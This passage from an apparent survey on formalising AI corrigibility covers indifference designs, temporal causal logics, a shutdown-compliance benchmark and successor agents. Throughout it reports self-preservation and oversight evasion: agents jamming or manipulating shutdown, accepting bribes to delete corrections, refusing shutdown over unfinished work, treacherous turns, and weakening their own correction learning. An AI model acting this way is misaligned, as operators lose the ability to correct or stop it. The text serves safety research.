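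The proof shows why obedience on distribution is too weak. Suppose an agent would ignore a request in some situation where nobody currently makes one. We can then change the human so that they do make the request in that situation, and suffer a heavy loss if the agent carries on. If the loss is large enough, the agent's policy is worse than shutdown. An agent's disobedience can therefore matter even if no request ever reveals it, because a human with different wishes would lack control over the agent.

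### Seeing a press and making one

Conditioning on an event and setting it by hand can give opposite results. In an earlier example, an operator presses the defier's button only when an alarm sounds, and whatever sets off the alarm also crashes the defier. The defier ends up off in every run with a press, so the probability of shutdown *given* a press is 1. But do(r = 1) makes the operator press the button without an alarm, and the defier keeps running. The results differ because a press set by hand is no longer evidence of an alarm.

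The same distinction explains a fault in utility indifference, the 2015 design that adds a balancing term to an agent's score after a press. Soares and colleagues write U_N for the score by the ordinary goal and U_S for the score by the shutdown goal. If the agent's first action is a, the balancing term is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The first part compensates the agent for what it would have expected to score without a press. The second part takes away what it expects to score by shutting down. With or without a press, the expected total is therefore

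E[U_N | not pressed; a]

In the earlier numerical example, ordinary work scored 10, shutting down after a press scored 2, and jamming the button subtracted 1 point. For an agent that leaves the button alone, the balancing term is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press followed by shutdown also scores 10. Leaving the button alone now scores 10 and jamming it scores 9, so the agent no longer has a reason to jam it.

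The fault lies in the words "given that nobody pressed". Soares and colleagues describe an agent that will score 10 if a coin comes up heads and 0 if it comes up tails. It can simply watch the coin, or it can build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. If it watches, the absence of a press tells it nothing about the coin:

E[U_N | not pressed; watch] = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

If it builds the arm, there is no press only when the coin comes up heads:

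E[U_N | not pressed; arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

So the agent builds the arm, although this does nothing to improve the coin's chances. The coin and the arm are harmless, but an agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people will press the button for it. Conversely, if the programmers would shut the agent down on hearing news that the agent considers good, the agent has a reason to change that tendency.

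An intervention removes the incentive. The operation do(not pressed) replaces the equation that links the button to the coin, but the coin is upstream, so it stays fair. Watching and building the arm are then both worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and if building the arm reduces the payoff at all, the agent won't build it. Soares and colleagues compared the fault to "managing the news", an old criticism of evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by conditional probabilities. They suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix it, but left the details to later work.

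### Objectives built on hypothetical requests

Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference* (2016) uses this cure. As Carey and Everitt present it, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

where R_N is the reward for the ordinary task and R_S the reward for shutting down properly. The agent prepares for a world where someone sets the request to "carry on" and for a world where someone sets it to "shut down". Since both worlds fix the request by hand, it gains nothing by influencing which one it gets.

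The second term rewards obedience even if the human never requests shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces full obedience if the penalty for staying on after a request is large enough, an obedient policy exists, and the resulting policies are cautious and ensure vigilance. Their corresponding result for utility indifference gives only obedience on distribution, and it assumes that every policy leaves some chance of a request.

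The assumption about vigilance is strong, because an agent with no reason to influence the human may still do so for other reasons. Carey and Everitt give an example in which the human prefers shutdown half of the time and asks for it in exactly those cases, unless the AI manipulates them. The AI's ordinary objective favours manipulation. A causally indifferent AI ignores the effect on the human's request, so it manipulates the human and then obeys whatever request results. The human's expected utility is −¼, compared with 0 if the AI is shut down.

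Other proposals also have the agent plan in a hypothetical world. In Koen Holtman's *counterfactual planning*, the agent looks for the best action in a model that deliberately differs from reality, such as one where the stop button has no effect, and then performs that action in the real world.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) turns almost any goal into a corrigible version of it. The method scores each action by the reward it is predicted to bring if the agent blocked all updates to its goal without sacrificing any reward. It trains the agent to pursue this score *myopically*, without trading it off against later scores. Accepting an update then doesn't lower the agent's score, because the score already assumes that the agent rejected the update. In tests on agents in simple grid worlds and on language models instructed through their prompts, such goals led the systems to accept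 shutdown and changes of goal.

The predictions in this method are "conditional on" preventing updates, and similar wording caused the problem with the coin. Here, though, conditioning and intervening agree if the agent is free to prevent an update however the coin lands, because supposing that it does so gives it no information about the coin. They would differ again if the agent could prevent updates only in favourable circumstances.

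### Interventions at a chosen step

The models so far don't represent time, so they can't express that the signal arrives at step 5 and the agent is off at step 6. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) adds time by having each equation compute a variable's next value from the values one step earlier. A sequence of exogenous values then produces a whole run. An intervention must specify a step as well as a value, and it overrides the equation only at that step.

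Their logic puts such interventions in front of LTL formulas. For example,

[p(5) ← 1] X⁶ off

evaluated at step 0, means that if we set the signal at step 5, the agent is off at step 6. (X⁶ stands for six X's in a row.) The complier's equation for off is "off at the next step if off or p now", so the formula is true of its quiet run. The defier's equation leaves out p, so the formula is false.

The logic doesn't allow G in front of an intervention, so "at every step, a signal would switch the agent off" takes a separate formula for each step. This is a small inconvenience for a machine with finitely many states. If its exogenous inputs eventually repeat, so does its run, and testing the steps before the loop and one pass through it is enough. Gladyshev and colleagues use the same repetition to check formulas, computing the run under the intervention until it starts to repeat and then evaluating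 the LTL formula along it.

Dividing time into steps also makes feedback easier to model. Standard causal models usually forbid cycles, because the equations for two variables that determine each other at the same moment may have several solutions or none. If every influence takes a step, each variable depends only on earlier values and no cycle arises. The model can then represent an operator who reacts to an agent's reports while the agent adjusts its reports to those reactions, as happens in persuasion.

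The modeller still has to decide how long a step lasts. Gladyshev and colleagues give two models of a worker with a deadline, identical except that a step is a minute in one and a second in the other, and show that an intervention has to be rescaled by a factor of 60 to have the same effect in both. This matters for a shutdown button if the agent checks for signals only once a minute, because it may miss a signal set for a single one-second step.

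*Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan, 2026) lets an equation return several possible values, so that a model produces a tree of runs. An intervention sets a variable at the chosen step on every branch. The paper proves that with infinitely many variables such models can simulate any Turing machine, so do() can apply to the inner steps of a program as well as to its inputs. However, no procedure can decide every question about these larger models, including whether a given signal would ever lead to shutdown.

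A tree of runs brings back the problem of rare accidents, because it doesn't show which branches are normal.

### Probabilities and changes of policy

Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti (2025), in *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes*, combine interventions with probabilities. A *Markov decision process* is a transition system in which the agent's action and the current state determine the probability of each next state. Their logic, PCFTL, has formulas of the form

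I@t.P≥0.99(φ)

which mean "if we had made the intervention I t steps ago, φ would have had a probability of at least 99%". With t = 0, the formula is about what would happen if we intervened now. With a larger t, it is about what would have happened in the past, with the same random factors that produced the observed run.

To hold those factors fixed, we infer them from what happened, change the model, and then run the changed model with the inferred factors. In one of Kazemi and colleagues' examples, a light switch works 90% of the time, and the light changes by itself 10% of the time when nobody touches the switch. The light is on, the agent does nothing, and the light goes off anyway. If we ran the step afresh with the switch flipped, the light would go off with probability 0.9. The counterfactual probability is 1, because whatever put the light out when the agent did nothing would also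 have put it out when flipping the switch made that outcome more likely.

This last step assumes *counterfactual stability*, which the probabilities alone don't establish. If the random factors behind flipping and not flipping were independent, the counterfactual probability would still be 0.9, and no amount of data on how often the light changes could distinguish the two models. Judging whether an agent would have obeyed on a past occasion requires a similar assumption, while predicting what it would do now requires only the probabilities.

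Kazemi and colleagues describe PCFTL as strictly more expressive than PCTL*, a version of CTL* with probability thresholds. Their proof shows that PCFTL can express everything that PCTL* can. The two operators from earlier sections show that it can also express something PCTL* cannot. The agent talks the first operator out of pressing the button, while the second never intended to press it. Under the policy of always talking, the two systems behave identically, so every PCTL* formula about their behaviour has the same truth value in both. If the intervention I replaces that policy with silence, the formula I@0.P≥0.9(F r), evaluated at the first step, is true in the first system and false in the second.

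As with counterfactual ATL, the model must specify how the second operator would respond to a silence that never occurs. Kazemi and colleagues mostly consider interventions that change a policy, so do(p = 1) doesn't fit their setting directly. An engineer could get a similar effect by treating the operator as the decision-maker and the agent as part of the environment, then replacing a policy of waiting with one of pressing.

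### Injecting requests into recorded runs

Nobody has an equation for how a language model responds to a shutdown request, but an experimenter can set the request by hand and observe the response. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) do this with recordings of agents at work. They cut a recording off at a chosen point, insert a shutdown request, and ask a model to continue. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its trusted operator. Postponing, refusing, and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

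The 63,000 tests covered seven models and 50 recordings from each of three datasets, with six versions of the request made at ten points in each recording. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). Rates varied widely between models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of its Terminal-Bench tests, while four of the seven models complied in every SWE-chat test.

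Each test is an intervention at a chosen step, so a defier can't pass by never facing a request. The rates estimate how often a model would keep working if one of these six kinds of request arrived at a random point in one of these three kinds of recording. They can't establish obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense, which requires obeying with probability 1. Each model had 3,000 tests on SWE-chat. Even if these had been independent, a model that disobeyed one request in a thousand would have had about a 5% chance of a perfect record. They came from only 50 conversations, so they were not independent.

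The results also depend on the trigger. In separate runs without the signature check, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. An unsigned request could come from the operator or from an attacker, so ignoring it isn't clearly disobedient. Biyani and colleagues also hid requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. The right response to these was to carry on, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. For these models, "a text that asks for shutdown arrives" and "the operator asks for shutdown" are different variables, and a model can respond well to one and badly to the other.

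Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason for not complying.

An ideal intervention changes the request and nothing else, but inserting a request may also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. For SWE-chat, the average estimate rose from 0.43 before the request to 0.79 after it. The same two models gave transcripts from real use an average of 0.81, so the rise may be only weak evidence that the request exposed the test. Transcripts from the two benchmarks scored above 0.9 even before the request. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the benchmark results would be too favourable.

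The tests further assume that the recorded history resembles one the model would produce itself. For the two benchmarks, each model continued a recording of its own earlier work, but on SWE-chat all seven models continued the same conversations. A model may therefore have received a history that it would never have produced, and its response may not predict what it would do in situations it gets itself into. The tests also don't carry out a shutdown. They record the model's reply to one request and block any further task commands, so a reply that counts as stopping doesn't prove that the agent would have stayed off.

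Inserting the request by hand also bypasses anything the agent might have done to prevent it, just as do(r = 1) bypasses the persuader's influence on the operator. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. They propose future tests that let agents influence whether and when a request is sent, for example by placing the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where an agent could tamper with it.

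## Staying corrigible through self-modification and successors

Most of the difficulty so far has come from the word "corrigible", but "stays" is ambiguous too. Let D be the condition that the agent is either off or corrigible in its present state. Like the predicate "ready", D can be true or false of a single state, so we can put temporal operators in front of it. Someone who claims that an agent stays corrigible may have any of these in mind:

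- D: the agent is corrigible now;
- G D: the agent is corrigible at every moment of the actual run;
- AG D: the agent is corrigible in every state it could reach, including states on runs that never happen.

The *expiring complier* has the complier's shutdown routine, but a scheduled update will delete the routine at step 10. The machine is corrigible at step 0, but G D is false even if nobody ever presses the button.

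The *opportunist* obeys every signal as long as it doesn't control the servers it runs on, but would ignore every signal if it did. An administrator could hand over control at any step but never does, and the opportunist does nothing to cause a handover. At each step of the actual run it would have obeyed a signal, so G D is true. AG D is false, because on some possible runs the administrator hands over control and the opportunist would then ignore signals.

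| Machine | D at step 0 | G D on the actual run | AG D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | True | True | True |
| Opportunist | True | True | False |
| Expiring complier | True | False | False |

Soares and colleagues mention an agent that is similar to the opportunist but more calculating. It pursues the goal its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Nick Bostrom calls this change a "treacherous turn", and it never happens if the agent never becomes that powerful.

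Whether the opportunist is corrigible even now depends on which circumstances D covers. The opportunist meets D if D covers only a signal that arrives before anything else changes. If D also covers signals that arrive after the agent's situation has changed, D already contains much of what AG was supposed to add.

G D may be enough for judging a finished run. But someone deciding whether to install an agent doesn't know which run will happen, so they must consider every run that might. In practice, the way to be confident of G D in advance is to establish AG D for a realistic model.

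In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) imagines an Unstoppable Weasel that gets into an agent's computer and chews the wiring until the agent's goals are scrambled. No agent can stay corrigible in a world with this weasel, so AG D is achievable only if the model excludes events like this from those it counts as possible.

### An agent with a price

Holtman also simulated an agent that stops being corrigible if someone offers it a large enough incentive. The agent runs a car factory and scores 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button to stop petrol production, it loses 2 points for each petrol car it makes. The agent can lobby to delay the button press, but a correction to its reward function removes its reason to do so.

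A visitor called the Bribal Cat then offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent turned down offers of up to four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied to delay the press. In some simulations where its lobbying was more effective, it foresaw the bribe and began to lobby before accepting it. An agent that expects to lose its corrigibility can therefore start to influence its operators while its original reward function is still in place.

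Holtman made the agent harder to bribe by subtracting 10,000 points for any change to its reward function. Those points are worth 5,000 petrol cars, so the bribe needed rose from six cars to 5,006. But a large penalty may lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites, and anyone who threatens to alter its reward function can extort cars from it. As written, the penalty also applies to changes the operators make, so it gives the agent a reason to resist being reprogrammed.

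### Obeying without passing obedience on

So far D has concerned a single agent. The 2015 definition also requires a corrigible agent to create new agents only if they are corrigible too. An agent can meet D at every moment and still violate this clause, as the utility indifference design shows.

Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent starting a construction project, for which it will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. Suppose that software which ignores the shutdown button is slightly quicker to write, and is therefore worth an extra 0.1 points by the ordinary goal. If somebody presses the button, machinery that carries on regardless costs 1,000 points by the shutdown goal. The balancing term, as in the last section, is the first score in the table minus the second:

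| | Machinery ignores the button | Machinery obeys the button |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score without a press | 100 | 99.9 |
| Shutdown score after a press | −1,000 | 0 |
| Balancing term | 1,100 | 99.9 |
| Total after a press | 100 | 99.9 |

The agent expects 100 points from the disobedient software and 99.9 from the obedient software, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it writes the disobedient software. If the penalty for runaway machinery were a million points instead, the balancing term would rise to 1,000,100 and the total would still be 100. In general, the agent prefers the option with the higher ordinary score, however small the gain and however large the loss as measured by the shutdown goal (Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper).

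If somebody then presses the button, the agent still turns itself off, but the machinery keeps running. The agent obeys at every moment as long as it never finds a way to gain by disabling its own shutdown.

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their desiderata. An agent that pursues its ordinary goal unless told to shut down has to take the extra 0.1 points, but an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour has to give them up. They leave open how much an agent should sacrifice to preserve that behaviour. An unlimited amount is a poor answer, since the agent might then waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

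Causal indifference, the design from the last section that adds the two scores, would do better here. The disobedient software would be worth 100 − 1,000 = −900 and the obedient software 99.9. But this works only if the score on the shutdown goal depends on the machinery, and the choice would still reverse if the disobedient software gained more than 1,000 points on the ordinary goal.

### A definition that refers to itself

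Let C be the set of corrigible agents. With the successor clause, the definition becomes:

x is in C if and only if x itself behaves corrigibly and every agent that x might build is in C.

C appears on both sides of the definition, so the definition is recursive. The recursion causes no difficulty for an agent that builds nothing, or for one that builds only agents that build nothing. But suppose a well-behaved agent builds only exact copies of itself. The definition then reduces to "x is in C if and only if x is in C", which is true whether or not we count x as corrigible.

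A set that satisfies such a definition is a *fixed point*. There can be several, and the smallest and largest are the *least* and *greatest* fixed points. We can think of them as two ways to draw up a list of approved agents:

- For the least fixed point, start with an empty list. Add a well-behaved agent only once every agent it might build is already on the list.
- For the greatest fixed point, start with every agent on the list. Strike off those that misbehave, then any that might build an agent already struck off, and so on.

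Suppose version 1 builds version 2, version 2 builds version 3, and so on without end, and every version obeys. Under the least fixed point, a version can count as corrigible only after its successor does, so none of them ever counts. The greatest fixed point includes them all, because nothing ever rules any of them out.

We want the greatest fixed point, because the least would rule out any agent that keeps updating itself indefinitely, even if no version ever did anything wrong. The greatest still excludes any version that misbehaves or leads to one that does. If version 7 ignored signals, we would remove version 7 from the list, then version 6, and so on back to version 1. Versions from 8 onwards would stay on the list if they and their successors behaved well.

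The always-operator has the same structure. G φ is true if and only if φ is true now and G φ is true at the next step. The greatest fixed point of this rule gives the usual meaning of "always". The least is true of no run, because runs never end and the checking would never finish. "Eventually" needs the least fixed point instead. F φ is true if and only if φ is true now or F φ is true at the next step, and the greatest fixed point of this rule would also be true of a run where φ is never true.

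We can therefore include the successor clause in AG D. The states have to record every agent descended from the original, and D has to be true only when each of them is off or corrigible. AG D then covers every new version and subsystem, however many generations follow.

### Protecting the shutdown goal

Holtman argues that the failure in the 2015 paper comes partly from its model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman places the reward function inside the world, where actions and accidents can change it. The agent uses its current reward function to judge what a later version with a different one would do.

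When somebody presses the button, Holtman's agent switches to a shutdown goal and receives a one-off correction to its score. The correction is what an agent with the ordinary goal would have gone on to score by that goal, minus what an agent with the current shutdown goal would go on to score by the shutdown goal. If these scores are 30 and 10, the correction is 20, and an agent that keeps its shutdown goal gets a total of 10 + 20 = 30 after a press.

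If the agent had replaced its shutdown goal, its later choices would be worse as judged by its present goal and might score only 4. The correction would still be 20, because it depends on what an agent with the original shutdown goal would have scored. A press would then be worth only 4 + 20 = 24, so the agent has a reason to keep its present goal. In the heavy machinery example, by contrast, the balancing term grew to cover the loss.

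Holtman proves this for a choice between two actions that differ only in whether they change the shutdown goal, assuming that a press has some chance of happening and that the changed agent would also be corrigible. Consistent with this, the simulated factory agent was indifferent to an edit that would raise the value of a petrol car after the press from −2 to 0.5, because it would still have built electric cars, but it refused edits that raised the value to 1 or more.

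The correction protects the agent's own goal but not its control over other machines. In another simulation, the agent could build a second assembly line run either by a sub-agent that stopped on command or by one that never stopped. Both lines cost the same, and the agent was indifferent between them. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any state in which an agent with the shutdown goal could no longer reach a minimum score, the agent built the line that could be stopped.

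However, the penalty would not detect a sub-agent that made only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counts only finished cars. For sub-agents like this one, Holtman expects advanced agents to want to keep control of what they build, since their own plans may change. That is plausible, but an agent that wants to control its sub-agents for its own purposes won't necessarily let its operators stop them.

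### What Holtman's proof assumes

Holtman proves that before a press, the agent acts exactly as if it had only the ordinary goal and the added penalty, and that after a press, it acts exactly as if it had only the shutdown goal. The main assumption is that in every world state, the agent chooses an action certain to leave its reward function unchanged. The Weasel violates this assumption, and so does the Cat if it offers enough cars.

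The proof establishes that the agent behaves as intended in every state, provided that its reward function survives in every state. The incentive to protect the shutdown goal makes survival more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Holtman thinks some such assumption is unavoidable.

The proof also assumes that the rest of the world responds the same way whichever of these goals the agent has. Otherwise the agent could build a device that sabotages electric car production if it detects an agent with only the shutdown goal. The real agent keeps its full reward function, so the device never goes off. But it still lowers what an agent with only the shutdown goal would have scored, say from 10 to 2. The correction rises from 20 to 28, and a press is now worth 38 instead of 30. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage" and presents a second design that avoids it.

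### A bound for agents that build agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies a game with a fixed number of rounds. In each round the agent can propose an action and wait for a human's approval, act without approval, or shut down. The possible actions include creating another agent. The agent's score has five parts, which reward it for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi weights the parts so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety.

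Nayebi's definition of corrigibility for this game is recursive because every agent that a corrigible agent creates must meet the same conditions in all later rounds. The game ends after T rounds, so every line of successors ends too, and the definition's least and greatest fixed points are the same.

The main result limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible:

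P(failure) ≤ ε × K × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε combines the errors in the agent's learned scores and in its planning. K is large if the safety margins in the weights are small. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a point in the next round counts compared with a point now. The last factor grows with T because a failure in a late round barely lowers the discounted total, so even a small error in that total allows frequent late failures.

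The bound is hard to use in practice because a small γ makes the last factor enormous, while the required safety margins become impossible to achieve if γ is too large. Nayebi puts the upper limit on γ at 1/3 at best, unless the designers also clip the rewards. At γ = 1/3, ten rounds multiply the error by about 29,500.

The stated conditions seem to require an even smaller γ. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is at most the weight on that part of the score, and it must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes all four safety weights. That weight is the smallest of the four, so the sum is more than four times as large, and γ must be below 1/9. Ten rounds then multiply the error by more than 435 million. Unless clipping changes these figures, the bound gives little information about an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

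Nayebi also stipulates that every new agent inherits the five-part score. The theorem therefore shows how an agent with this score behaves if its successors have the score too, but not that a corrigible agent would *choose* to build corrigible successors. It covers only one agent's failures, so a bound for a whole family would have to add up the failures of all its members.

If an attacker rewrites a successor, nothing guarantees that it still has the score. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can construct an agent that runs it and misbehaves exactly when the program halts, so a general test for corrigibility would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If an agent on the approved list violates corrigibility, we will eventually have reason to remove it, but we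 can't always tell in advance that an agent will never do so. Nayebi therefore recommends checking a fixed number of steps.

### Remaining teachable

A more recent paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), defines safety as the ability to be corrected. It considers agents that can edit how they learn, and calls an agent *teachable* if, after any sequence of permitted self-modifications, the agent can still take in new information from humans, such as corrections and revised constraints, and use it in its decisions. A modification is permitted if the agent's own control layer or an external safeguard would let it through.

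This definition has the form of AG because it requires the agent to remain able to learn from correction along every sequence of permitted edits, including those it never makes. Wang and colleagues call teachability a "long-horizon invariant". As with G(off ∨ ready), the condition inside the invariant is counterfactual, since it concerns what would happen if somebody corrected the agent.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections. It repeatedly edits its learning rule so that corrections have less effect, while it continues to improve at its task. If each edit halved the effect, ten edits would reduce it to less than a thousandth of the original. The agent might still accept every correction and run the update procedure, but almost nothing would change. Tests of its present behaviour could miss this. Wang and colleagues propose a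 minimum learning capacity that no edit may go below, and regular tests of how much a batch of corrections changes the agent.

Teachability means that correction can work, while corrigibility means that the agent will tolerate it, and an agent can have one without the other. A compliant agent that has lost its ability to learn still shuts down when asked. An agent that can learn from corrections might also prevent anyone from sending them.

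The definition also depends heavily on what decides which edits are permitted. Wang and colleagues recognise that an agent may be able to edit its own control layer. An agent that did so could permit itself previously forbidden edits. An external safeguard prevents this only if the agent does not break through it. If the opportunist would break through its safeguard after gaining control of its servers, the edits it made then would not be permitted, so it could still count as teachable.
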